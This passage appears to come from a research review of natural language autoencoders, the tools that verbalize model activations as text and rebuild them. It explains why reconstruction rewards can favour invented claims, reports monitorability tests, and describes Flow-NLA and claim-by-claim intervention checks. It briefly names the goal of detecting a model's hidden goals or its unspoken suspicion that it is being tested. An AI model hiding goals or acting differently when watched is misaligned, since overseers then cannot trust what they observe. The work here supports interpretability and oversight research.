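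Zhang and Turner found the same trend in their ordinary NLA, whose share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent during reinforcement learning. In the NLA that started from false descriptions, the share rose, but only from 0.08 to 0.7 percent.

Training removes words that carry no information. When Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the warm start, the sentence disappeared within the first 12 percent of reinforcement learning. It took up space and, because it never varied, couldn't help the reconstructor. However, a false detail can survive if it varies with the activation.

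A small calculation shows how training can even prefer a false claim to a cautious one. Lek and colleagues note that, for activations and guesses of length 1, the lowest average loss a reconstructor can achieve for a text z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the mean of all the activations for which the verbalizer writes z. Suppose seven activations stand for the days of the week and are evenly spaced around a circle, as in the simplified example with SAEs. If the verbalizer always writes "a day of the week", the seven activations average to zero and the loss is 2. Now suppose it names a particular day, is right 30 percent of the time, and otherwise picks each of the other six days equally often. The mean for each name then has a length of 0.3 − 0.7/6, or about 0.18, so the loss falls to about 1.63.

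These texts would name the wrong day seven times in ten and still get a higher reward than a description that is always true. "Probably Monday" would be more honest than "Monday" and could get just as high a reward, but the reward doesn't favor it. The details in an NLA's text may therefore be useful clues even when they are poor descriptions.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

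Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this problem lies in the objective itself. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from text that identifies it, even if the text doesn't explain what the activation does. They imagine a description claiming that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to identify the activation, the second can be true, false or absent without changing the score.

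A true description of an activation can omit how the model computed it. When a model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, an intermediate activation represents Texas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first indicates how the model arrived at it. If both descriptions led to the same reconstruction of the activation, training would not favor either one.

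Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could reply that deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld answer that deleting false claims related to the text also hurts reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, as we would expect if the reconstructor responds to closeness to the text rather than truth. All the deleted claims were about the input, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what the model was doing with it.

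Their argument about the objective is sound, and it applies especially to concepts that have no name. A label forced on such a concept only has to be closer to the right activation than to any other. Chalnev generated a description for each of 1,000 activations, rebuilt an activation from each description, and found that the nearest original was the correct one 95.7 percent of the time. That could happen even if every description was badly worded, as long as the descriptions differed. Chalnev similarly concludes that the result mostly confirms that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good.

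Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, cites this result and tests the difference between identifying an activation and telling true descriptions of it from false ones. Denamganaï rebuilds an activation from each of two texts and checks which reconstruction is closer to the original. With a released natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5 7B, an activation's own description gave a closer reconstruction than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons.

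Another model then rewrote each description to change a single claim, for instance by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original scored better than the altered version only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95 percent interval is 47 to 73 percent, which is compatible with guessing. Changing one claim increased the angle between the reconstructed and true activations by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, so this measure was more sensitive to wording than to meaning.

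The test relies on a strong assumption, which Denamganaï states, that the verbalizer's original description is true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6 percent of the claims made by a released NLA for the same model were unsupported or contradicted. If the original claim was invented, neither it nor the altered version was true, and we should expect a result near 50 percent. Repeating the test only with claims that the conversation supports would give a fairer estimate. Denamganaï also proposes training an NLA to prefer true descriptions over similar false ones, which might help because the current loss never compares two descriptions of the same activation for truth.

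### Rewarding a description for what it rules out

Lek and colleagues also change the reward, because under the original one a description can rule out many possible activations without scoring any higher. The lowest possible loss depends only on the mean of the activations that fit the description. In their example, an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left cancel, so the mean is zero and the lowest possible loss is 2, the same as with no description.

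Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text:

x = a·h + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

where ε is random noise. The reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the true activation points right and the noisy copy falls between right and up, "horizontal" settles the matter. The reward adds up how well the text helps at many noise levels, so the verbalizer gets credit for narrowing down the possibilities even when the mean stays the same.

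The table compares Flow-NLA with standard NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves. "Questions answered" is the share of simple questions about the source text that a language model could answer from the description.

| Model | Method | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
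| Qwen2.5 7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA makes fewer false claims than the standard method without losing much useful information, so descriptions can be informative without so much invention. But most of Flow-NLA's claims are still unsupported. It also doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection, because the reward still depends only on how well the text helps to predict the activation. In the weekday example, a verbalizer that named the right day 30 percent of the time would still earn a higher reward than one that always wrote "a day of the week". Lek and colleagues acknowledge that a richer reward doesn't guarantee that a description is supported by the source or faithful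 to what the model computes.

Flow-NLA may still help with concepts that lack a name. People often describe these by saying roughly what they are and what they are not. The standard reward can give such a description no credit, while Flow-NLA rewards it for every possibility it excludes.

### Testing the claims one at a time

The most direct answer to the criticism is to check claims by intervention, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the rabbit. Šekrst and Geld propose doing this routinely. A researcher would edit one claim about what an activation does and rebuild the activation from both versions. If the two results are the same, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim, and the researcher would mark it as unverified. If they differ, the researcher would add the difference to the model's activation and check whether the behavior changes as the claim predicts. Researchers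 would also report claims that identify an activation separately from claims about its role, so readers can see which ones the score supports.

Even a successful intervention can have more than one explanation. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that they changed what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that changing a representation of the instructions, or a tendency toward certain answers, could have had the same effect. They add that independent checks are hardest to find for the tasks where people most want to use NLAs, such as detecting hidden goals or a model's unspoken suspicion that a conversation is a test.

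Interventions that edit the text also can't test a concept that the text leaves out. To look for such concepts, one could subtract the rebuilt activation from the original and train an SAE on the remainder. Units that were easy to label would point to nameable concepts that the verbalizer had left out, while those that were hard to label would need the same tests as any other unnamed component. The search would still miss any nameless concept that the reconstructor had recovered from a quotation, because the subtraction would have removed it.
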